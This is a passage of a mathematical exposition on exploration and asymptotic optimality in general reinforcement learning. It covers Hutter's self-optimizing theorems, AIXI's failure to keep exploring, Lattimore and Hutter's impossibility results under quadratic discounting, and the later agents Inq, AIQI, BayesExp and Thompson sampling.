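Under a quadratic discount, the agent never gives up on the second arm for good. After a failed pull at step 100, one more pull at any step after 203 is better than none, because by then the arm has had time to change and a pull loses little value. We can show that the agent learns to act optimally by considering a simple policy that pulls the second arm once at step k, then stays with whichever arm is better. If the second arm starts giving reward before step k, this policy finds out at once and loses nothing. If the arm never gives reward, the policy loses 0.5/(k + 1), which tends to zero as k grows. By Hutter's theorem, the gap between the Bayes-optimal policy's value and the optimal value then tends to zero as well. With γ = 0.9, this argument fails because the simple policy's loss when the arm never gives reward is 0.05 for every k.

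The same paper by Hutter has a version of the theorem for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps and no discount. If some policies achieve nearly the best possible average reward in every environment as m grows, the Bayes-optimal policies do too. But each m has a different policy, so this version, unlike the discounted one, can't show that a single agent improves with age.

### Exploring for a negligible part of the horizon

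The first theorem is useful only where a suitable yardstick exists. Hutter's second theorem shows that one exists for ergodic Markov decision processes if the discount satisfies γₖ₊₁/γₖ → 1. In these environments, which here have finitely many states and actions, at least one policy visits every state infinitely often. An agent can therefore always return to an earlier state, so it can recover from any mistake.

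The yardstick policy for step k ignores the past and acts at random for Δ steps. Because the environment is ergodic, random actions eventually reach every state. If there are n states and a actions, and no possible transition has a probability below q, the agent reaches any given state within n − 1 steps with probability at least (q/a)^(n−1). The expected number of times it sees each possible transition is therefore proportional to Δ. It estimates the transition probabilities from these counts, with errors that shrink like 1/√Δ, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. It never sees impossible transitions, so it correctly estimates their probability as zero. As Δ grows, the value of this policy approaches the optimum.

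The random phase costs at most the share of the weight that falls on it, which is 1 − Γₖ₊Δ/Γₖ. If neighbouring weights become nearly equal, then for any fixed Δ this share tends to zero. Δ can therefore grow too, as long as it grows slowly enough for the share to keep shrinking. (In one line of the printed proof the ratio of neighbouring weights tends to infinity, a misprint for 1.)

Under the quadratic discount, if an agent of age k explores for Δ steps, those steps carry a share Δ/(k + Δ) of its remaining discount weight. If Δ = k^(2/3), exploration grows slowly enough for this share to shrink toward zero as the agent ages. At age 1,000, the agent explores for 100 steps, which carry 9% of the remaining weight, and its estimates have errors on the order of 10%. At age 1,000,000, it explores for 10,000 steps, which carry 1% of the weight, and the errors are on the order of 1%.

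A geometric discount fails the condition because its ratio is always γ. With γ = 0.9, ten random steps use up 65% of the weight at every age. A longer experiment uses up more of the weight, and a shorter one leaves larger errors. The bandit shows that a better proof would not remove this obstacle. Suppose another policy has pulled the safe arm at every step so far. Trying the other arm now loses 0.05 in the world where that arm is a dud, while never trying it loses 0.5 in the world where it is the better arm. If the agent waits before trying it, the agent loses something in both worlds, and the two losses still sum to at least 0.05. So no policy is self-optimizing even for these two worlds. A geometric agent could do better on histories it produces itself if a programmer told it to try each arm once at the start, but the Bayes-optimal policy doesn't do this when the other arm is too unlikely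 to be good.

Together, the two theorems imply that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing in any countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, such as the class of those with rational transition probabilities. Hutter describes this as the first purely Bayesian policy known to be self-optimizing for ergodic Markov decision processes. Earlier self-optimizing policies were either built by hand or Bayesian with a bounded horizon.

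The horizon doesn't have to be proportional to age, since the square-root and near-harmonic discounts also satisfy the condition. The universal discount, which Hutter favoured a year later, does not satisfy it, because its weights are powers of 2 and the ratio between neighbouring weights could tend to 1 only if K(k) eventually stopped changing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the universal discount, although another proof might.

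The theorem is also no useful guide to how soon an agent will learn. With ten states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of one half, the lower bound on the probability of reaching a given state within nine steps is 1 in 262,144. Most environments are much easier to explore than that, but an agent whose horizon grows with age may have to live a very long time before the guarantee becomes useful.

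### Experiments that can't be undone

As the horizon grows, losing a fixed number of rewards matters less to an agent, but losing all future rewards matters just as much. Suppose that in one world the untried arm gives a reward of 1 for ever, as before, and in another world pulling it ends all reward for ever, even from the safe arm. After a history of safe pulls, an agent that pulls the untried arm at once loses nothing in the first world and 0.5 in the second, while an agent that never pulls it loses 0.5 in the first and nothing in the second. An agent that pulls it later, with a share s of its discount weight still to come, loses 0.5(1 − s) in the first world and 0.5s in the second. The two losses always add up to 0.5, whatever the discount and the agent's age. They can't both tend to zero, so no class that contains both worlds has a self-optimizing policy.

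Both worlds are easy to program, so the class of all computable environments contains them. Hutter's first theorem remains true, but its premise is false for that class, so the theorem gives no guarantee about AIXI.

Whether a growing horizon helps depends on which worlds the agent considers possible, as well as which one it lives in. In the first bandit, the untried arm gives a reward with probability p, and an agent that pulls a dud loses only one step. If the agent also assigns probability q to the arm being a trap, then as it ages, the loss from a harmless dud vanishes and the value of pulling approaches 0.5 + 0.5(p − q). If q is at least as large as p, the agent never pulls the arm. Experience won't change this, because the safe arm gives 0.5 in all of these worlds and so provides no evidence about the other arm. An agent that considers only ergodic environments will eventually explore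 an ergodic world, but AIXI, which considers all computable environments, might not explore the same world because it assigns too much probability to traps.

### AIXI can stop exploring for good

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would at least be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. This is a much weaker requirement than self-optimization, because only the average gap has to vanish, and only on the agent's own history. Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010. As Lattimore and Hutter describe his result, every Bayesian agent with a static prior, not just AIXI, fails to be weakly asymptotically optimal in some computable environment. A static prior is one that the designer fixes at the start and that only Bayes' rule revises. The key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments and after some histories.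 The title of Orseau's later version, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), also limits the result to agents whose horizon a program can compute.

This argument, which is not Orseau's, shows how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring even if its horizon grows, and why a computable horizon helps. It uses a discount with a computable horizon, such as the quadratic discount, and two environments that each contain a lever.

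In the first environment, the agent earns 0.5 at every step as long as it leaves the lever alone. If it pulls the lever at step t, it earns nothing until the remaining discount weight falls to 1/t of what it was at step t. Then everything goes back to normal. For a quadratic agent, the penalty for pulling at step 100 lasts 9,900 steps.

Suppose the agent kept pulling the lever forever. The value of its policy at each pull would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero. As Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, so its estimate of that value would also tend to zero. But the true environment is deterministic, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. In that environment the agent can earn 0.5 at every step by leaving the lever alone, so its estimate for its best policy is always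 at least w/2. This contradicts the assumption, so there must be a step T after which the agent has served its last penalty and never pulls the lever again.

The second environment is identical to the first up to step T. After that, pulling the lever gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. This environment is also computable, because T is just a number. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it acts the same way. In the second, it never pulls the lever, and the gap stays at 0.5.

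The penalty has to end, because an agent in a permanent trap would count as optimal. It also has to outlast almost all of the agent's horizon, or a far-sighted agent might accept it repeatedly. A computable environment can set such a penalty for any computable horizon, including one that grows quickly. It can't do so for the universal discount, whose horizon outgrows every computable bound, so this argument doesn't apply there.

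A bad enough prior can stop AIXI from exploring under any discount. Leike and Hutter choose an arbitrary computable policy, possibly a very poor one, and construct a "dogmatic prior" for it. This prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so no observation makes the punishment seem less likely. With Leike and Hutter's constants and a tolerance of 0.1, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as the policy's expected value under the usual mixture is above 0.1. A longer horizon can't help, because the punishment is permanent and so covers the whole horizon under any discount.

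The dogmatic prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter present it as the result of an unlucky or adversarial choice of programming language. Orseau's result is harder to dismiss because it holds for every static prior. The geometric agent in the first bandit stops exploring without learning anything about the other arm, and keeps its 5% doubt forever. *From AGI to ASI* is therefore too generous in describing AIXI as exploring until it is certain enough about its environment and then stopping naturally. AIXI is optimal only on average under its prior, which does not rule out failure in some environments.

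In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, Orseau takes the view that AIXI's behaviour is still the most rational available, even where it is suboptimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives a reason to agree. An agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything, because one more attempt at anything might lead to perfect rewards for ever. The paper proves that such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, unless near-perfect rewards for ever are already within reach.

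## Why can a far-sighted agent fail to learn every computable environment?

AIXI can miss a better reward because it stops exploring, but more exploration does not solve this problem under every discount. In their 2011 paper on asymptotically optimal agents, Lattimore and Hutter show that a single policy can learn to act optimally, on average over time, in every computable environment under geometric discounting, but that no policy can do so under the quadratic discount, however much it explores.

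They keep the setting simple. Environments are deterministic and computable, so a program can work out each observation and reward from the history and the latest action. A policy is deterministic too: it is a function that gives exactly one action for each history, though it may be a function that no program can compute. Their negative theorem has three parts:

- If the discount is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment.
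- No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all of them.
- If the weights are 1/(k(k+1)), no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all of them, whether a program can compute it or not.

The proofs about strong optimality and about the quadratic discount use the same method. Each assumes that the policy does well in a plain world, then builds a locked world that looks the same to that policy but contains a reward it never finds. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so it behaves the same way in both worlds as long as they give it the same rewards.

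### Strong optimality rules out long tests

Suppose an agent has two actions, up and down. In the plain world, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives none, so the best policy always goes up and has a value of 0.5 at every age. The value of a strongly optimal policy must approach 0.5. If the policy goes down for a run of steps that carries at least a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value at the start of the run is at most three-quarters of 0.5, or 0.375. If it kept making such runs, its value would keep falling to at least 0.125 below the optimum, so there must be some age T after which it never makes one again.

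The locked world is identical until T. After that, going down still earns no reward until the agent completes a run of downs that covers just over a quarter of the discount weight remaining when the run began. From the last step of that run onward, each down earns a reward of 1. An agent that starts going down at any age after T, and keeps going down, has a value of at least 0.75. The strongly optimal policy never completes the run, so its value is at most 0.5 and stays at least 0.25 below the optimum forever.

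With γ = 0.95, the first six steps carry just over a quarter of the total discount weight. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop going down six times in a row, and after that it cannot discover that a sixth consecutive step down would give a reward of 1.

Lattimore and Hutter conclude that strong optimality essentially requires the agent to stop exploring, after which the environment can change without the agent discovering it. Strictly, only the long tests have to stop. If the horizon grows, the agent gives up a vanishing share of the remaining weight by taking a single step down, so it can keep taking such steps for ever. Single steps don't help the agent, because the lock opens only after a long run of consecutive steps down.

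The policy can be incomputable, because the locked world depends on it only through the number T, and a program can contain any number, even one that nobody knows how to find. But the program also has to compute how many steps carry a quarter of the weight, so the proof needs a computable horizon, a slightly stronger condition than the theorem states. The proof therefore doesn't cover a discount with computable weights and an incomputable horizon, such as the never-rising discount built earlier from programs that halt, even though the theorem as stated does.

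This part of the theorem does not cover Hutter's universal discount 2^(−K(t)), because no program can compute its weights. Lattimore and Hutter think some incomputable discounts probably allow strongly optimal policies, but they expect those discounts to be pathological and unrealistic. This part also does not cover policies that choose actions at random, because their probability of exploring can fall to zero while they still explore infinitely often, as *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* notes.

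### A world built against a computable policy

The argument against computable policies is nearly the same as in reward-summable environments. An environment can simulate the policy and reward only actions that differ from the policy's. Here every such action earns a reward of 1, not just the first, so the policy's value is always 0 and the best possible value is always 1.

Shane Legg used the same kind of construction in his 2006 work on prediction, and Lattimore and Hutter don't claim the idea is new. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so this part of the theorem also holds for the universal discount, although they state the theorem for computable discounts.

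The result means that nobody can build such an agent, because it would have to be incomputable. Lattimore and Hutter are not very worried by this, because the environment in the proof is about as complex as the policy and works against it at every step, and most environments an agent is likely to meet are not like that. An environment that contains another learning agent might be, and then each agent could need to be more complex than the other, without limit.

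This argument doesn't apply to incomputable policies, because a world that simulated such a policy would also be incomputable. Ruling out incomputable policies for the quadratic discount requires returning to plain and locked worlds.

### The quadratic agent's dilemma

A weakly optimal policy can keep making long tests as long as the share of its time they take up tends to zero. The third part of the theorem shows that a quadratic agent can't make the tests it needs and still meet this condition.

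In this plain world, up pays 1/2 and down pays 1/2 − e, where e is some fixed cost between 0 and 1/2. Suppose the policy goes down at every step from t to 2t. At any age s in the first half of this run, from t to 1.5t, the rest of the run carries a share 1 − s/(2t+1) of the remaining weight, which is more than a quarter. The policy's value at s is therefore below 1/2 − e/4. These ages make up a quarter of the first 2t steps, and at the other ages the value is at most 1/2. The average value over the first 2t steps is therefore at most

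1/2 − (1/4)(e/4) = 1/2 − e/16

If the policy made such runs infinitely often, its average value would keep falling to this level, so it could not converge to 1/2. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such runs.

Let T be any step after the start of the policy's last long run. The locked world is the same as the plain world until T. From then on, up still gives a reward of 1/2, and down gives 1/2 − e until the agent has gone down at every step from some age t to 2t, with t at least T. After that, down gives 1. For example, if the policy's last long run began at step 500, T can be 501, and the earliest run that opens the lock lasts from step 501 to step 1,002.

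The paper's printed definition of the locked world gives a reward of 1/2 for going down before the lock opens and 1/2 − e for going up. This can't be the intended version, because the difference would be observable as soon as the policy went up after T, and the paper's next calculation uses 1/2 − e for going down.

An agent that starts going down at age t gives half of its remaining weight to the run and half to the time after it. Apart from a one-step correction that vanishes as t grows, the value of doing so is

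½(½ − e) + ½ × 1 = 3/4 − e/2

With e = 1/4 this is 5/8. The supposedly optimal policy never opens the lock, so its value is at most 1/2 and stays at least 1/8 below the optimum. Its average gap is therefore at least 1/8 in the limit, so the policy isn't weakly optimal. The locked world again depends on the policy only through T, so it is computable even if the policy isn't.

The size of e hardly matters to this argument. Weak optimality rules out any lasting average loss, so the policy can't keep making long runs forever, even if they lose only a little reward. The run also doesn't have to double the agent's age. If a run from t to 1.1t opens the lock and e is 0.01, the same reasoning applies, and the policy ends up about 0.45 below the optimum.

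If the policy stops making long tests, it fails in some locked world, but if it keeps making them, it fails in the plain world, where they are a pure waste. It can't learn which kind of world it is in without testing, and one failed test doesn't rule out a locked world, since the lock might only work at a later age.

### A geometric agent can afford to keep testing

For geometric discounts, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. The agent has a list of all these environments. Except during bursts of exploration, it acts optimally for the first environment on the list that agrees with everything it has seen so far. At each step n, it starts a burst with probability 1/n, and the burst lasts log n steps. The construction assumes that there are only two actions, and during a burst the agent chooses between them by a coin flip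 at each step.

The proof runs as follows, with one step added:

1. The model eventually stops changing. The agent moves down the list only when it sees something that contradicts the current model, and it can never move past the true environment. The final model may still be wrong about actions the agent hasn't tried.
2. At almost all ages, the final model correctly predicts what its own plan will bring over any fixed number of steps. If it kept making mistakes about this, the agent would follow the plan, see a contradiction and drop the model.
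3. Suppose that, for a lasting share of the agent's life, some other plan is better by a fixed margin. The model must be wrong about what that plan would bring within some fixed horizon of h steps, since a model that was right about both plans would choose the better one. So if the agent followed the better plan for a horizon, it would see a contradiction.
4. Bursts start at infinitely many of those ages, and eventually every burst is longer than h. In each one, the coin flips have the same small chance, about 1 in 2^h, of following the better plan for the whole horizon. Over infinitely many bursts, this happens with probability 1. The agent then drops a model that was supposed to be final, which is a contradiction.
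5. The bursts take up a vanishing share of time, so the agent's average value approaches that of its model's plan, which is optimal on average.

The second step is not in the printed proof, which relies instead on a lemma that whenever the model's plan is much worse than the best plan, trying the best plan will contradict the model. The lemma is false as stated. Suppose going up gives a reward of 0.5 and going down gives 0, and the model correctly predicts the reward for going up but predicts a reward of 1 for going down. The model's plan is then to go down, which is much worse than going up, but going up would never reveal the error. The theorem still holds because the agent goes down whenever it isn't exploring, and going down reveals the error at once.

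A probability of 1/n makes exploration rarer with age without ending it. With a constant probability, the agent would spend a fixed share of its life exploring. With a probability of 1/n², it would expect to start fewer than two bursts ever. The sum of 1/n is infinite over all ages, and also over any set of ages that keeps making up a fixed share of the agent's life, so the agent explores infinitely often at such ages. If a better plan were available only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the sum would be 2 and the agent might never explore at the right step, but weak optimality allows mistakes that rare.

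The bursts must get longer even though the horizon stays fixed. For an agent with γ = 0.95, bursts of 14 steps would cover half of the weight, but they might never find a reward that takes 20 steps to unlock. Bursts that last log n steps at age n grow without limit, so they eventually cover all but an arbitrarily small share of the weight. With logarithms to base 2, they reach the 14-step half-mass horizon at age 16,384 and the 90-step 1% horizon at an age of about 10²⁷.

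The exploration bursts still take up very little of the agent's time. On average, the agent has spent about (ln n)²/(2 ln 2) steps exploring by age n. That is 34 steps by age 1,000, or 3.4% of its life, and 138 steps by age 1,000,000, or 0.014%. A coming burst also lowers the agent's value beforehand, but only for about one horizon, which is a fixed number of steps per burst.

Exploring so rarely makes the agent learn extremely slowly. Suppose it has to go down 14 times in a row to open a lock. A fair coin takes 32,766 tosses on average to produce a run of 14 heads, and the agent's expected number of exploratory moves doesn't reach that figure until it is more than 10⁹² steps old. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that limiting behaviour is mathematically convenient, but that in practice people usually care about what an agent does much sooner.

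Fixing all the coin flips in advance would make this policy deterministic, like those in the negative theorem. For each environment, the chance of getting a sequence of flips that fails is zero. There are only countably many environments, so the chance of getting a sequence that fails in any of them is also zero. At least one fixed sequence therefore works in all of them, so randomness does not explain the contrast with the quadratic discount.

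The policy is incomputable, as the negative theorem requires. Even a computer with a source of random bits could not run it, because no program can list exactly the computable environments and so find the first one that fits the history. A program can do this for some narrower classes. For example, a computer with random bits could run the policy for the class of deterministic Markov environments with finitely many states and rational rewards. Lattimore and Hutter did not know whether any policy that can be run with random bits could be weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, but they thought it unlikely.

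They also believed that bursts of this kind would fix AIXI, which Orseau had shown stops exploring in some environments, but left the proof as an open problem. Ordering the list of environments by complexity would make their own policy behave much like AIXI with added exploration. Either agent would have to choose its own actions, though, because its model could still be badly wrong if another policy had controlled it until now without exploring.

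### What one test costs

An agent gives up little reward by testing for locks that take only a tiny part of its horizon to open. Locks that take many horizons aren't worth opening, because almost none of the agent's discount weight falls on the rewards beyond them. But locks that take around one horizon are worth finding, even though the agent gives up a lot of reward to test for them. An agent that has to find every reward worth having must therefore sometimes spend about a horizon testing for a lock.

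The table gives the share of its life an agent has spent on a test when the test ends, if the test lasts one half-mass horizon.

| Discount | Test begins at age 100 | At age 10,000 | At age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 12% | 0.14% | 0.0014% |
| Square-root, e^(−√t)/√t | 12% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Power, t^(−3) | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Quadratic, 1/(t(t+1)) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Power, t^(−1.5) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
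| Near-harmonic, 1/(t ln² t) | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |

For a quadratic agent, the link between time spent and average value is exact in the plain world. If the agent gives up one unit of reward at step k, its value at each earlier age t falls by γₖ/Γₜ, which is t/(k(k+1)). Adding this up over the ages from 1 to k gives

(1 + 2 + … + k)/(k(k+1)) = 1/2

So each unit of lost reward adds exactly one half to the running total of value gaps. A run from t to 2t loses about te units, which adds te/2 to the total and e/4 to the average over 2t steps. The e/16 in the proof is a cautious lower bound. For a geometric agent, each lost unit adds almost 1 to the total, but its tests have a fixed length, so their effect on the average fades as the agent ages.

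Testing less often doesn't make the quadratic agent weakly optimal. Suppose it tests only three times in its first two billion steps, starting at ages 1,000, 1,000,000 and 1,000,000,000. Its average value recovers almost completely between tests, but falls to about e/4 below the optimum by the end of each test. Weak optimality requires the average to converge, and it can't if the drops stay the same size, however rare they are. If the agent copied the geometric policy's schedule, starting a test at each age n with probability 1/n and continuing it until age 2n, it would spend about half its time testing.

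The theorem compares each agent with the best value under its own discount. A far-sighted agent has a harder standard to meet because it gives more weight to rewards that take longer to find, but a geometric agent doesn't necessarily earn more reward. In the quadratic proof's locked world, an agent with γ = 0.95 would probably never open the lock either. At age 1,000, the run of downs lasts 1,001 steps, and rewards after it carry about 5 × 10⁻²³ of the agent's weight. The agent therefore loses almost no value under its own discount by ignoring the lock, although its long-run average reward stays near 1/2 when it could be 1.

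### Between logarithmic and linear horizons

Lattimore and Hutter proved their results for only one family of short-sighted discounts and one far-sighted discount, and they guessed how far each result would extend. They believed that no weakly optimal policy exists for any computable discount whose horizon exceeds some fixed fraction of the agent's age at infinitely many ages, though they expected the proof to be messy. This would cover all the power discounts and the near-harmonic discount. Lattimore later proved in his doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, that no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal under such a discount.

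They expected their policy to work, with longer and more frequent exploration bursts, as long as the horizon stays below a constant multiple of log t. This seems slightly too optimistic if the agent still explores by flipping coins. Suppose the horizon is c log₂ t steps. A burst at age t then follows a particular plan for a whole horizon with probability t^(−c). If c is above 1, these probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent can expect only finitely many successes even if it starts a burst at every step. A smaller tolerance means a longer horizon, so if the horizon grows like log t, c exceeds 1 once the tolerance is small enough. Coin flips are enough for horizons that grow more slowly than log t, provided the agent starts bursts more often than with probability 1/n.

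The two conjectures leave a wide gap that includes the square-root discount. This discount's half-mass horizon is about 1,387 steps at age 1,000,000. A test of that length takes only 0.14% of the agent's life, so the time spent testing gives no reason to expect failure. But an agent choosing actions by coin flip would have only about a 1 in 10⁴¹⁸ chance of following a given plan for 1,387 steps, so an agent with this discount would need a better way to choose what to test. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter listed as an open problem the complete classification of discounts by whether they allow a weakly optimal policy.

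## Which guarantees survive when the horizon grows?

Leike stresses that the impossibility theorems for strong and weak optimality hold only for deterministic policies. Three of the four later agents in the table below make some of their choices at random. What each agent can guarantee depends on how fast the horizon grows:

| Agent | Permitted horizon | Gap between the agent's value and the optimum |
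|---|---|---|
| Inq (2019) | Bounded | Converges to zero with probability 1 (strong optimality) |
| AIQI (2026) | Bounded | Eventually stays at or below a chosen ε, with probability 1 |
| BayesExp (2013) | Grows more slowly than age | Running average converges to zero with probability 1 (weak optimality) |
| Thompson sampling (2016) | Any, if the discount is summable | Expected gap converges to zero (optimality in mean) |

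### Bounded horizons

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter introduced Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Their theorem covers all computable environments, including random ones. It requires a bounded horizon: for every ε, some fixed number of steps must cover all but a share ε of the remaining weight at every age. At each step, Inq does the following:

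1. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and finds the action with the highest expected discounted reward, as AIXI would.
2. For every length m, it finds the m-step plan, or expedition, from which it expects to learn the most. It does the same for m-step expeditions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago.
3. It takes the next action of each expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)).
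4. Otherwise, it takes the action from step 1.

Information gain measures how much the observations would change the agent's beliefs. The caps keep the total probability of exploring at or below 1, because the m expeditions of length m together contribute at most 1/(m(m+1)), and these bounds sum to 1 over all m.

Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to draw that expedition three times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/36, so the chance is at most 1 in 46,656. This is how Inq avoids the theorem's conclusion about deterministic policies. A deterministic agent that begins a long test is certain to finish it, so its value drops at the start. Inq will probably abandon an expedition at the next step, even halfway through, so its value stays close to the optimum.

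The proof first shows that the agent's total expected information gain is finite. This holds because Inq's prior favours simple environments slightly more strongly than AIXI's does, which gives it finite entropy. For each m, the expected gain from the most informative m-step expedition therefore tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Once that gain is close to zero, the agent must already predict the results of all m-step plans almost correctly. If m steps cover nearly all of the agent's remaining discount weight, the plan it rates best is then nearly optimal.

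Only this last step uses the bound on the horizon. Inq's predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps, but longer predictions may take longer to become accurate. If the error in predicting m steps ahead at age t were m/t, it would go to zero as t grows for every fixed m, but an agent whose horizon equals its age would always have an error of 1 at its horizon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter suspect that Inq isn't strongly optimal under a growing horizon. They suspect more tentatively that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

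Kim and Lee published another agent for bounded horizons in February 2026. Their AIQI doesn't model the environment at all. Its four fixed settings are a return length H, a number M of levels for rounding returns, a period N and an exploration rate τ. At each step, it does the following:

1. For each action, it predicts the discounted reward it would collect over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. Its predictions come from Bayesian mixtures that learn from the returns of earlier actions.
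2. With probability 1 − τ, it takes the action with the highest predicted return. Otherwise, it chooses an action at random.

The agent must wait H steps to see an action's return, so it uses N separate predictors (N ≥ H), each of which learns from every Nth return. The theorem also assumes that the candidates in each mixture include the correct predictor (a "grain of truth"), even though which predictor is correct depends on the agent's own behaviour.

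For γ = 0.95 and a permitted gap of 0.1, it is enough to predict returns over 149 steps, round them to 2,000 levels, use 226 predictors and explore with a probability of 1 in 2,000. For a constant factor of 0.9999, which a quadratic agent reaches at age 10,000, the sufficient settings under the same theorem include predicting returns over about 138,000 steps and exploring with a probability of 1 in a million. Since a quadratic agent's factor keeps rising towards 1, no fixed settings would be enough for its whole life.

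In the appendix where they go beyond geometric discounts, Kim and Lee require that the ratio of each weight to the previous one eventually stays below a fixed number less than 1. The square-root and quadratic discounts both fail this condition because their ratios tend to 1.

### Horizons that grow more slowly than age

Lattimore's doctoral thesis of 2013 introduced BayesExp, which explores in phases as long as its horizon. As Leike describes it, the designer chooses a sequence of tolerances εₜ that falls to zero, and the agent then repeats this cycle:

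1. It calculates how much information it would expect to gain over the next Hₜ(εₜ) steps if it only tried to learn.
2. If the answer is more than εₜ, it follows the most informative plan for all of those steps.
3. Otherwise, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for one step.

BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class of environments, provided that Hₜ(ε) never shrinks with age and that Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ grows more slowly than t. A rough count shows that the second condition limits exploration to a vanishing share of the agent's life. If the agent can expect to gain at most C units of information in its life, and each exploration phase up to age t brings more than εₜ, there are at most about C/εₜ phases. Each lasts at most Hₜ(εₜ) steps, so together they take up to about C·Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ steps.

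If the horizon grows more slowly than age for every fixed ε, the designer can always find tolerances that fall slowly enough. For the square-root discount, εₜ = t^(−1/4) works. The ratio Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ is about 22% of the agent's age after a million steps and 1.4% after a trillion. For the quadratic discount, no choice of tolerances works, because Hₜ(εₜ) alone exceeds the agent's age once εₜ is below one half.

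Under the square-root discount, an agent that explored by coin flip had almost no chance of carrying out the right test. BayesExp avoids this problem by working out which test to run and then completing it.

BayesExp is a deterministic policy if it has a fixed rule for breaking ties, so its guarantee complements Lattimore's impossibility theorem for horizons that keep pace with age. For deterministic policies and computable discounts whose horizons never shrink, the two theorems together answer the question that Lattimore and Hutter left open in 2011 by showing that a weakly optimal policy exists exactly when the horizon grows more slowly than age.

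### Any summable discount

William Thompson proposed the idea behind Thompson sampling in 1933 for bandit problems. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments. Their version also uses tolerances εₜ that fall to zero:

1. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current posterior weights.
2. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for Hₜ(εₜ) steps.
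3. It updates its beliefs and draws again.

The horizon sets how long the agent acts on each draw, but the theorem holds however fast the horizon grows. For any summable discount and any countable class of environments, the agent's expected gap from the optimum tends to zero.

In deterministic environments, if the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, it follows the corresponding plan, receives less reward than expected and discards that environment. Acting on a draw that is too pessimistic may reveal nothing. But the agent also keeps drawing environments similar to the true one, and acting on those brings rewards that would be impossible in the pessimistic ones.

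The growth of the horizon doesn't matter in the general proof because a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own future become accurate over the whole infinite future at once, not just over a fixed number of steps. That future includes acting on the draws still to come. If an environment's posterior weight never falls below w, the agent draws that environment twice in a row with probability at least w². When this happens, the agent follows the environment's optimal plan for at least a full horizon from any point in the first phase. Its predictions about this plan must therefore become accurate too, however long the horizon is. The growth of the horizon can matter for Inq, because its chance of completing an expedition shrinks as the expedition gets longer.

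Suppose the agent draws an environment ρ while the true environment is μ, and that the optimal plans for ρ and μ each have nearly the same value in both environments. The plan for ρ then earns nearly as much in μ as it does in ρ. In ρ, it earns at least as much as the plan for μ, which earns nearly as much there as it does in μ, where it is optimal. So the agent loses little by following the plan for ρ.

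Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, even under geometric discounting. Leike and colleagues describe a world in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other starts a detour with no reward. The agent can't rule out that the detour will at some point lead to a better reward, so it tries the detour infinitely often. After the first step, the best course in the true world is to turn back, but the agent is committed to the plan for the world it sampled, so it takes the second step. At that point, its value is below the optimum by at least (γ − γ²)/2, or about 0.024 for γ = 0.95.

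They leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter cite their proof as showing that it is, but the proof establishes only optimality in mean. Cohen, Catt and Hutter also ran approximate versions of the agents in simulated grids with a single reward dispenser, using γ = 0.99. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Thompson sampling did worse than the other two on a 20 × 20 grid. They suggest that a Thompson agent wanders at random instead of looking in new cells when it draws a world whose dispenser is too far away for its planner to reach.

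### Why optimality in mean is possible under quadratic weights

For a deterministic policy in a deterministic world, the expected gap equals the actual gap, so optimality in mean would imply strong optimality, which is impossible under any discount with a computable horizon. A Thompson agent can be optimal in mean under quadratic weights only because it chooses at random whether to run each test.

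The plain and locked worlds of the 2011 proof show how this works. Each step down gives a reward of 1/2 − e instead of the usual 1/2, but a locked world has a lock that becomes active at some step T. From then on, going down from any age t to 2t opens the lock, after which going down gives a reward of 1. Suppose a Thompson agent considers the plain world and one locked world for each T, and that it is in the plain one. The following argument isn't in the paper.

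Each completed run of downs rules out every lock that was active when the run began. The remaining locks become active only later, and their total prior weight shrinks towards zero as the agent ages. The probability that the agent draws a locked world therefore tends to zero, and so does the probability that it is in the middle of a test that loses reward at any given age, which is why its expected gap can vanish.

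No finite number of failed tests rules out every lock. A lock that the agent hasn't ruled out keeps at least its prior weight, so with probability 1 the agent keeps drawing such locks and runs infinitely many tests. Each run from t to 2t takes up half of the agent's life so far and, as in the 2011 proof, pulls the running average of the agent's value to at least e/16 below the optimum. With quadratic weights, the Thompson agent is therefore optimal in mean but not weakly optimal in this class of worlds.

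### Tests that the agent can abandon

The Thompson agent's value drops because it commits itself to each test. A different randomised policy avoids these drops under the same quadratic weights. This construction was made as a check on the 2011 theorem and doesn't come from the literature:

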